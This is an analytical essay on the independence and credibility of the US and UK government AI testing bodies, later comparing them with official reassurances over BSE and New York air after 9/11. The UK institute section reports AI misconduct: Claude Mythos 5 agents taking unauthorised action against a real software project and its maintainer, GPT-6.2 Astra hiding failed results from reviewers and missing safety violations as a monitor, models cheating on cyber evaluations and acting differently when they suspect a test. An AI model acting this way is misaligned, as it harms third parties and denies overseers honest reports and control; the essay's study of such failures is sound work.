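Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense). Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing a booming industry's products, and Energy has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. But the main interventions of 2026 came from the White House, which also directs those departments, so a move would not have prevented them. More money would not have prevented them either. A statute would protect the centre's existence. It would do more for the centre's credibility if it also required publication within a fixed period, with a narrow exception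 for security, and limited the grounds for removing a director.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes fixing the executive order instead. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The research centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, so the plan could start fairly soon. But they depend on government sponsors, and the department appointing them includes the NSA, so the plan would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

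### Findings, publication and use

Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a CAISI finding, and several results in the published evaluations don't fit the administration's story well. In May 2026, seven months after Lutnick declared DeepSeek far behind, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the company's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found the model cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone bending results to suit the Secretary would have left out the cost comparison. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

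The GLM-5.2 assessment, which came out after the halt, is just as measured. CAISI judged the model "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and possibly harder to hijack than other open Chinese models. It included error bars, described its set-up and warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. It also reported that a special prompt from Z.ai had raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, and that it had used the prompt anyway. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, but NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, quotes Z.ai's market value as of that day, so someone was still editing the text on the day of release. Updating a market value is harmless, but it shows that someone could make more significant changes between the end of testing and publication.

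British and American testers evaluated Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that on average the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. That result was welcome in Washington, but the testers also reported that Kimi K3 had completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside, and added that the simulation had no active defenders.

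Political influence is much easier to document in actions that don't require changing test results. The White House reportedly removed a director and stopped publication, Lutnick turned a limited comparison into a claim about all foreign AI, and the June decisions went ahead with little sign that CAISI's tests mattered.

The evidence that the centre's findings have not been altered comes entirely from reports on Chinese models, where an honest evaluator and the administration usually want to say similar things. The temptation to soften a result would be greater with American models, and outsiders cannot read those evaluations. The Commerce Department could release an old evaluation with the dangerous details removed, so readers could compare it with what the developer said about the same model.

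## The UK AI Security Institute

Unlike CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute regularly publishes results for American models. In 2026 it released evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak remembers hearing that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies the institute would test had helped persuade the government that it needed a tester. Sunak announced the institute that November at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*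 argued that governments could regulate AI well only if they understood it better than they did at the time, and that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive national-security knowledge.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. Its staff say they designed it like a start-up inside government. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director. By November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

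### Testing without certifying

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute declined to treat its evaluations as certificates of safety, saying the science was "too nascent". It saw other uses for its tests, such as checking companies' claims about their models and preparing the government for new abilities.

This reason for not certifying models may disappear if the science matures. But even perfect tests would not determine *R*, how bad a false clearance is relative to a false alarm. The institute seems to have partly recognised this, since the same document gives governments a significant role in setting thresholds and notes that 27 countries and the EU had agreed on that role at a summit in Seoul.

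The institute has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. In a safety case, the developer has to make the argument and an evaluator can look for flaws in it. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, although someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

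The institute showed similar restraint in its first overview of the field, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests and aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what AI can do. It makes no policy recommendations. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a political message in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that such evidence about AI would help the country to "unlock its benefits for growth" while keeping safety central.

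People with opposite views can use evidence presented in this way. In May 2026, for example, the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. One minister might conclude that companies should slow down, and another that Britain should spend more on AI for defence. The institute doesn't have to take a side, and both ministers can keep trusting its figures.

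Not certifying models protects the institute in two ways. If a model it tested later causes a disaster, the institute will not have called it safe. Companies also have less reason to withhold models from a tester that can't fail them. But the Red Book's division between assessment and management depends on a manager who receives the assessment and has the power to act on it. No British law gives anyone this role for frontier AI, so if the institute reports an alarming finding, nobody has to decide what to do about it.

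Outsiders may also treat the institute's involvement as approval. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 says that the institute found vulnerabilities, and readers could easily assume that the institute's testers were satisfied with everything else.

### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company network without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

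These are all findings, and the institute stated three conditions under which they hold. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than the testers intended.

Evaluators normally switch off safeguards when testing what a model can do. Without defenders, the test could not show whether a security team would have noticed the intruder and shut it out. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge. The models started with more access than the designers had planned, so the runs don't show whether they could have gained it by themselves. Real attackers sometimes begin with a stolen password, so the test may still resemble a realistic attack. Repeating the runs with the error corrected would show how much it mattered.

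A perfect score also leaves some statistical uncertainty. Ten successes in ten independent runs, for example, are compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate as low as 74%, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. This uncertainty hardly matters when judging danger, since a model that breaks in three times out of four is alarming enough. Counting only completed runs could matter more if some runs ended early because the model was failing.

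Evaluators also have to check how the model succeeded, which means reading the record of each run as well as counting the successes. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through a flaw in the test, its score is weak evidence of what it could do on real networks.

The institute added that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. OpenAI set the threshold for that rating and judged that its models met it, and the institute then offered evidence for that judgment. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved the Critical level for models that could, for instance, plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A hardened network with no planted way in is a good way to test that ability, but the missing defenders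 and the extra access weaken the test, so "supports" is about as strong a word as the evidence allows.

The institute gave no verdict on whether OpenAI should offer either model to the public. OpenAI had already introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so this publication came too late to inform public debate about that release.

Agreeing with OpenAI was also fairly easy. Rating its own model Critical goes against a company's commercial interest, so few people will suspect an evaluator of confirming the rating as a favour. The institute's independence would be harder to maintain if a developer rated its own model harmless and the institute's results suggested otherwise, because the institute would have to contradict a company whose permission it needs to test the next model.

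### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during one of the institute's own cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took sustained, unauthorised action against a real software project and its maintainer. The agents had internet access, and the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted.

Internet access can make a test more realistic, but when safeguards are missing, it also makes an accident more likely and more serious. People will judge an evaluator of dangerous abilities, like a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, by its containment as well as its results.

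The institute had good reason to expect trouble before the July failure. In March it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the software containers meant to hold them. In April, by its own account, an agent inside one of its test environments identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. These experiments make the July failure harder to excuse, although the institute had at least published its warnings.

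The institute then disclosed the incident itself. Its report describes unsanctioned action "directed at real people and organisations", which is plain language for a public body describing its own mistake. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

Staff investigated by replaying the scenario under varied conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only questioned the model about its values would therefore have given false reassurance. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute reported both results, although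 reporting only the fall in attacks would have pleased Anthropic. Readers could therefore see that the newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test.

All this is good evidence of the institute's honesty, but weaker evidence that it has found every cause of the accident, because the staff were investigating their own organisation. The October study is mostly about why the model attacked. Outsiders would be more credible judges of why the model was able to reach a real project, which is a question about the institute's engineering and management. Anthropic also examined the incident, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but it had its own reputation to protect.

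On balance, the disclosure probably helped the institute's standing with the public, but it may have made developers more wary. They hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and before doing so again, they will want to know that the tests stay inside the test environment. Any company that would rather not cooperate now has a defensible reason to refuse.

### The letter of 29 November

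The institute had mostly reported on what models could do until Sunday 29 November 2026, when its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about where the whole field was heading. The institute and No 10 both published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham appeared that same day before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees.

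In their central sentence, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could, on the current course, grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that this could have "potentially significant consequences for harm".

The hedges in this sentence qualify different things. "Could" and "potentially" concern likelihood, but neither gives a number. "Highly uncertain" concerns the directors' confidence in their evidence. "On the current course" makes the forecast conditional on companies and governments carrying on as they are. A reader can't tell whether the directors put the probability at 10% or 60%. A prime minister might reasonably act in either case, but not necessarily in the same way.

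The directors were much firmer about the present. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes them as writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that these techniques will be "adequate for substantially more capable systems". Faisal quotes slightly different wording, that no reliable evidence suggests the techniques "can ensure the safety of more capable systems". The difference matters because a technique can be adequate without ensuring safety. In both versions, the directors reported a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, which is weaker than evidence that they will fail.

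The institute can reasonably be firmer about the present, because its staff can test today's techniques. Its forecast depends on how quickly companies hand over AI development to AI, and for that it relies heavily on what the companies tell it. Faisal reports that Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

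The institute has its own evidence that oversight is getting harder. In its evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and when it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That figure rose to 51% when the transcripts included the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that someone was examining it. These results are good reason to worry about using one model to supervise another. The directors had to use judgement to go from these results to a forecast about the whole field, and "highly uncertain" is a fair description of that forecast.

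Neither Faisal nor The Straits Times reports any request by the directors. The proposals they describe are Burnham's. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with four principles: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. As part of this plan, the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Drafting standards brings it closer to risk management than testing does, because a standard has to state how much risk is acceptable or leave that decision to someone else.

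Burnham kept more of the hedging than politicians often do. He read the central sentence aloud to the MPs, including the words "highly uncertain", and said that the outlook was not "all doom". But he introduced the sentence, which was the directors' tentative forecast, as the institute's conclusion. He also based a much more confident speech on it, telling the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

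The headlines kept "could" and dropped "highly uncertain". The Straits Times included the full hedge in its article but not in its headline. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) went online just before 3 pm, nearly half an hour before No 10 published the letter, so its first readers could not have checked the headline against the original. The headline of Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, changed the claim. The directors had compared two rates of progress, but a reader of this headline would expect machines to escape human control soon. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026) called the letter ominous.

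Burnham's office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. No 10 was therefore probably preparing an announcement before the letter formally arrived, and the letter then appeared on the afternoon when it would be most useful to him. This doesn't show that anyone in government influenced what the directors wrote, and Parliament may well need to hear a warning about fast-moving risks as soon as possible. But an evaluator can lose credibility by issuing a warning, as well as a reassurance, at a convenient moment for a minister. The institute could guard against this by publishing such assessments on dates fixed in advance.

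### Access by permission

The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out and with attracting talented staff despite paying less than the private sector. They also argue that its approach, which depends on seeing the most advanced models before release, is under threat.

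In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, where Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". The institute had received Claude Mythos before the European Union did, which made voluntary access look better than legal power, but that access depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep giving it.

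The American testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 gives developers that want to stay on good terms with Washington a reason to let American testers go first, and British testers may then get the model too late to influence its release. Britain could pass a law requiring access, but most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Ministers' strongest option would be to make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company could respond by launching there later or not at all.

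The AI Security Institute still publishes unfavorable findings about the companies it depends on, as its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks shows. But outsiders can't tell whether it ever softens or delays a result to stay on good terms with a developer. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with fewer ways to check.

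Its closeness to ministers raises a similar problem. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was at the same time AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister. An adviser who knows the test results first-hand can correct a minister who is about to exaggerate them, but an adviser also helps the government get what it wants. If the same person oversees the tests and advises on the policy, critics of the policy have a reason to doubt the tests, even if she keeps the two jobs strictly separate. Publishing a list of the decisions she stays out of would take little effort and would reduce that doubt.

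Moves between government and AI companies have also caused concern. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. ARIA is separate from the institute, but her question about when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal to resolve applies to both.

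The institute's sponsoring department also has reasons to want good news about AI. Commenting on the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Narayan treated growth and safety as supporting each other, and they often do, since people avoid technology they don't trust. But they can conflict, for example when a finding would delay a product or drive away an investor. Britain faced a similar conflict when one ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting people who ate beef. There is no public evidence that the department has altered the institute's findings, but the institute has no statute of its own to protect it if the department tried.

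### The Commons committee's proposals

On 18 November 2026, eleven days before the directors wrote their letter, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies many gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. The report praises the institute's work as invaluable but states that it "is not a regulator". The committee found that while companies cooperate only by choice, nobody can be sure that they will share new models before launch, report incidents, or act if a public body disagrees with them about a model's safety.

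The committee identified ten gaps, and several of them concern the institute directly. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model. Nobody routinely verifies companies' safety claims independently, because the institute can only check what a company lets it see. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

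The first item on the list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of the thresholds at which risk becomes too high. This is the ratio *R* again. The committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept, and so about *R*, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers informing them. Under this approach, the institute would remain an assessor and ministers would become managers with real powers.

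The order in which Parliament fills these gaps could matter a great deal. A right of access would strengthen the institute without changing its job, since its staff could publish an unwelcome result and still expect to see the next model. A power to stop releases is riskier for the institute. If the institute held that power, any test could lead to a ban, so developers would have reason to share as little as the law allowed and to dispute every finding in court. If ministers held it without published thresholds, they would press the institute for a yes or no each time, because they would want scientific cover for the decision. Parliament should therefore set thresholds before it creates the power to stop releases, or at least at the same time.

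If the institute had legal powers, it would also need better scrutiny. In July, the committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry on AI and work. According to a letter of complaint published by the UK Parliament, the request was not confirmed until September, and the date then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The committee told the institute that this was not how it expected public institutions to work with Parliament. The scheduling failure was minor, but the institute particularly needs to be available to MPs because it asks the public to trust tests it can't fully publish.

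The committee wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together, and it recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights. It concedes that no single approach would be enough. Burnham's four principles overlap with the committee's findings on transparency and verification, but he presented them as the basis for an international agreement. An agreement among the G20 would not by itself give a British minister the power to demand a model or stop one. By convention, governments reply to select committee reports within two months, so a full response is due by mid-January 2027.

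## Official reassurance without enough data: British beef and New York air

The Commons committee wanted researchers to inform decisions about AI risks and ministers to make them. British ministers had a similar arrangement for beef in 1989, but they still gave the public far more reassurance than the science supported. American officials did much the same about the air in New York in September 2001. In both cases there was a written warning, but most people heard the reassurance without the warning.

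### The Southwood report

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") slowly destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986 and soon traced it to feed made partly from the remains of other animals. The disease belongs to a family that includes scrapie, which kills sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and always fatal human illness. Nobody knew whether people could catch BSE by eating beef, and there was no quick way to find out because these diseases can take years or decades to cause symptoms.

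The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) had to both support farmers and the food industry and protect consumers. In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead an independent working party of four scientists, none of whom specialised in this family of diseases. Southwood later told a public inquiry that before the group started work, MAFF's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of it. Southwood also said he had worried that people would pillory him for wasting public money. Even if nobody asks an assessor to consider public spending, he has started doing the manager's job once he worries about it.

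In February 1989, the group reported that the risk to people "appears remote" and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. An important reason was an analogy with scrapie, which had been present in British sheep for over 200 years with no evidence that people had caught it. That is evidence about BSE only if BSE behaves like scrapie. Even many millions of mutton meals therefore amounted to something like a single observation, much like many attempts at one AI test task.

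Southwood's group warned that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious", and that it might be a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance.

Readers needed this warning as well as the word "remote", because the case for precautions depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose "remote" meant a probability of 1%, and letting infected meat through was 200 times as bad as taking safe meat off the market. If *R* is that ratio, the threshold for acting, 1/(1 + *R*), would be 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the remote risk would be about twice the level needed to justify precautions. The group gave no such numbers, but "extremely serious" implied that *R* was large.

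### How ministers dropped the warning

At first ministers passed on almost the whole judgement. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows that the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, gave the "remote" assessment and the comparison with scrapie in a March 1989 answer. He added that the implications would be "serious" if the assessment proved incorrect, but left out the word "extremely". It also shows that the House of Lords had received the same account on 28 February.

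On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked whether MAFF had assessed the hazard from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because the government was destroying cattle with visible symptoms but had no way of spotting the others. Donald Thompson, a junior minister, replied in Hansard that the Southwood report found it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. He left out the warning and did not mention incubating animals. By 26 May the government's summary in Hansard had also dropped the word "appears", and said the report had "concluded that the risk of transmission to humans was remote".

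Each of these summaries is defensible by itself, since Southwood's group did think the risk was remote. But within three months a provisional judgement had come to sound like an established fact, although nobody had learned anything new about whether people could catch BSE.

On 13 June MacGregor announced a ban on putting brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle offal into human food. Southwood's group had advised keeping such offal out of baby food only, and the wider ban became one of the main protections against infection. Yet according to Hansard, MacGregor presented it as a matter of "extreme prudence", just after repeating that the working party regarded the risk as remote. Slaughterhouse workers who believed him had little reason to worry about missing a few scraps. In 1995, government vets making unannounced visits found nearly half of the slaughterhouses handling the offal improperly,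 and inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

Officials kept largely the same message when new evidence appeared. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a spongiform disease. This suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie was not known to infect, which made the analogy with sheep much weaker. John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera, and the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, assured the public that everyone could eat beef safely.

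### March 1996 and the Phillips Inquiry

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that scientists had found a new form of CJD in ten people, all unusually young for the disease. The government's advisory committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef.

The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain, but for years nobody knew how high the toll would go. In August 2000 Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that it might reach 136,000 in the worst case consistent with the data. The count may still rise, because a survey of stored appendixes, published in 2013, found signs of the abnormal protein in about one person in 2,000, and nobody knows whether any of these carriers will fall ill.

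It is much harder to say how many of the 178 would have lived if ministers had kept repeating the warning. Many probably caught the disease before 1989, when almost nobody in government suspected a danger to people. Southwood wrote that we may never be certain whether even one death resulted from the failure to enforce the rules strictly after that year (Southwood, in *'Too secret...too late'*). The damage to the government's credibility is easier to establish. In 1996, after repeated reassurances, the public learned that beef had probably infected people.

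A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips took two and a half years and published 16 volumes in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed that the risk was remote, so they concentrated on preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry judged this campaign of reassurance a mistake. It thought most of the protective measures sensible, but criticised delays in introducing them and lax enforcement.

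The inquiry also explained how honest officials could go so wrong. Many of them recognized a potential risk when they considered the matter objectively, but they behaved as if its probability were zero. In a passage quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, the inquiry wrote that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

Phillips criticised advisers as well as politicians. He found that people kept citing the Southwood report as if it had proved the risk remote, but also that the working party had not explained its reasoning well enough. For example, it never made clear why offal unfit for babies was acceptable for everyone else. One of his lessons was that advisers "should not water down" an assessment of risk for fear of alarming the public. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that this had happened repeatedly.

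Phillips and Southwood took different views of how MAFF handled its duties to both consumers and beef farmers. The Phillips inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers. Southwood thought MAFF had been "too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry", and that this led to secrecy, a late start and an over-optimistic reading of scientific advice. Phillips had far more evidence, and Southwood had reason to prefer an account in which others misread his report. But the two views are compatible, because officials can lean towards an industry they deal with every day without having a policy of doing so. Even if Phillips was right on every point, consumers who heard from MAFF that beef was safe could not tell at the time whether the ministry was trying to protect them or to support beef farmers.

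### The Food Standards Agency

The new Labour government opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported, under an Act of Parliament passed the previous year. Just Food, a trade publication, described the agency as a response to the BSE crisis and credited it with giving the independent, straightforward advice that people had lacked during the crisis.

The Act made three relevant changes. It gave the agency the main objective of protecting public health and consumers' other interests in food, so the agency has no duty to promote farming. It made the agency a non-ministerial department, so a board runs it rather than a minister, although ministers appoint most of the board and the agency answers to Parliament through health ministers. It also let the agency publish its advice to ministers, after weighing the public interest against any need for confidentiality.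 Ministers still make the law and may reject the advice, but they can't easily misrepresent advice that the agency has published.

The arrangement worked well in a dispute over older cattle. Since 1996, Britain had kept meat from cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply because older animals were more likely to carry advanced BSE. In July 2003 the agency's board advised that testing these cattle could replace the ban, and published its advice. Ministers were more cautious and asked for more work on the testing system. They announced the change in December 2004, and the ban ended in November 2005. Throughout, the public could see how the assessors judged the risk and that ministers had chosen to wait.

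The agency was independent of ministers, but not everyone thought it was neutral. In 2005 Baroness Dean, a Labour peer, reviewed its first five years and found that most people she consulted thought it acted independently. But many also felt it had strayed from the evidence when it seemed to speak in favour of genetically modified food and against organic food.

The power to publish also did not protect the agency from losing some of its responsibilities. It had argued with food companies for years over "traffic light" labels showing how much fat, sugar and salt a product contained. In 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England to the Department of Health, and labelling unrelated to safety to MAFF's successor. After horsemeat turned up in products sold as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office found that the split had confused people about who was responsible for what.

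A year later the agency hesitated to use its power to publish. It was surveying fresh chicken for campylobacter, the most common bacterial cause of food poisoning in Britain, and had planned to name the supermarkets in its results. After the industry lobbied it, the agency published the first results in August 2014 without the names, which it released only in November. The law permits the agency to publish its findings but does not generally require it to, so people who dislike a finding still have a reason to press for delay.

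### "Safe to breathe"

The World Trade Center's twin towers collapsed on 11 September 2001 and covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. Fires at the site burned until December. One week after the attack, Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in a press release that she was "glad to reassure the people of New York and Washington" that their air was safe to breathe.

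The EPA's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, spent more than a year investigating this and other statements. Inspector General Nikki Tinsley praised the staff for doing "a commendable job" in an unprecedented disaster (*Statement of Nikki L. Tinsley, Inspector General, U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2003). But the office's report, *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), concluded that the agency did not have enough data and analysis on 18 September to call the air safe.

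Officials in the EPA's New York office told the investigators that the statement was meant to cover only the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults in the general public. It did not cover children, the elderly or workers at the site. The 2001 press releases generally mentioned only the exclusion of workers. They could have included all the limits in one sentence: asbestos in the outdoor air is unlikely to cause long-term harm to healthy adults away from the site.

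The dates on which the EPA first had results show why the narrower sentence would have been wise.

| Pollutant | Sampling began | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in dust | 11 September | 12 September |
| Asbestos in outdoor air | 12 September | 13 September |
| Benzene in air | 16 September | 17 September |
| Mercury in outdoor air | 16 September | 18 September |
| Dioxin in outdoor air | 16 September | 28 September |
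| PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) in outdoor air | 16 September | 28 September |
| Fine particles in outdoor air | 21 September | 4 October |

Much of the delay was unavoidable. Police were treating the area as a crime scene, the power was out, and the EPA had evacuated its office half a mile away. These are good reasons for not having data on fine particles by 18 September, but they are not evidence that the air was safe.

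### The asbestos benchmarks

Even for asbestos, which the EPA had measured, officials had no benchmark based on health. For air, they borrowed the EPA's limit for letting children return to a school after asbestos removal, which was 70 asbestos structures per square millimetre of filter. The agency chose that limit in 1987 because sampling filters already had roughly that much contamination before use. A reading below 70 therefore meant that the sample had no more asbestos than an unused filter might have had in 1987, and filters had since become much cleaner.

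Their limit for dust was 1% asbestos, the smallest amount the usual microscope method could measure. More than a quarter of the dust samples analysed by 18 September exceeded it. The day after Whitman's statement, an EPA branch chief who had testified as the agency's expert on asbestos wrote in an email that "1% asbestos in a material is not a safe level of asbestos".

The measurements also had weaknesses. By 17 September the EPA had collected 69 air samples for the most sensitive kind of analysis, but the laboratory could not read 24 of them because dust had clogged the filters. Clogging is most likely where the air is dustiest, so the readable samples probably made the air look cleaner than it was. From 18 September officials also used a method that counts only fibres longer than 5 micrometres, although a study at the site found that most fibres there were shorter.

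For most other pollutants, EPA staff took limits designed for 30 years of exposure and adjusted them to one year. They did this in an emergency, without peer review, although the agency had standing science advisers. They had no limits for spending a few hours in a thick dust cloud or for breathing many pollutants at once. One medical expert told the investigators that the dust's alkalinity and its tiny shards of glass might together have caused many of the reported breathing problems, a danger that a reassurance about asbestos does not address.

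### The White House edits

For several weeks after the attack, the EPA could not issue a press release without approval from a contact at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates environmental policy. Investigators from the EPA's Office of Inspector General compared a draft of the 16 September release with the published text. EPA staff had made every change the contact suggested, and each change added reassurance or removed caution.

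The draft reported higher levels of asbestos in dust from Water Street, in the financial district, and raised a concern for people who might return to offices there the next day. The published version removed both statements and said instead that the air met workplace standards and was "not a cause for public concern". The draft also reported that seven dust samples contained 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos, against the 1% limit. The published version kept the figures but called them "slightly above" the limit, although they were two to three times as high. The contact also asked for a quotation from the head of the federal workplace-safety agency, who said it was safe for New Yorkers to return to work in the financial district. Wall Street reopened on Monday 17 September.

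The edits went beyond a single release. The EPA's head of communications told the investigators that the contact had removed advice to residents to have their homes professionally cleaned, and had discouraged her from publishing information about the risk of fine particles to sensitive people. He told her that health advice should come from New York. The draft of an earlier release, of 13 September, said the EPA considered even low levels of asbestos hazardous in this situation, but the published version told the public to be "very reassured". The investigators found no record of who had made that change or why.

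Whitman's chief of staff said that the EPA and the White House jointly owned these texts, and that the White House had given final approval. National security and the wish to reopen Wall Street had been among the considerations, the chief of staff said. The head of communications said of the 16 September release, "I did not feel like it was my press release." The White House council's officials declined to meet the investigators, so their reasons for individual edits are unknown.

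### The defence and the health record

The EPA's leaders had a reasonable case. They replied that Whitman was answering a public worry about asbestos, that the press release described the monitoring behind her statement, and that coordination with the White House was normal in a catastrophe. They added that the agency had put its data on a public website. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the agency had tried to hide results. Officials also had to consider the harm that unnecessary panic or a closed city could do. When residents and workers sued, a federal appeals court observed in 2007 that the threat of liability might lead officials to say nothing in a future disaster.

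The narrower claim also held up fairly well at first. More than a year after the attack, a draft EPA evaluation concluded that people outside the site were unlikely to suffer harm from the outdoor air, apart from what they breathed in the first few days. Experts interviewed for the investigation generally agreed that airborne asbestos beyond the site had not significantly raised the public's long-term risk. But a statement can turn out to be partly right even if there wasn't enough evidence for it when it was made. Officials who wanted to reopen the city had good reason to accept some risk, but they should have acknowledged it openly instead of saying there was none.

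Workers at the site, whom the reassurance was not meant to cover, suffered most. In early results from a Mount Sinai School of Medicine study, 78% of the rescue and recovery workers sampled had lung ailments and 88% had ear, nose or throat problems in the months after the attack. By September 2023, illnesses linked to the site had killed 343 members of New York's fire department, as many as died on the day of the attack.

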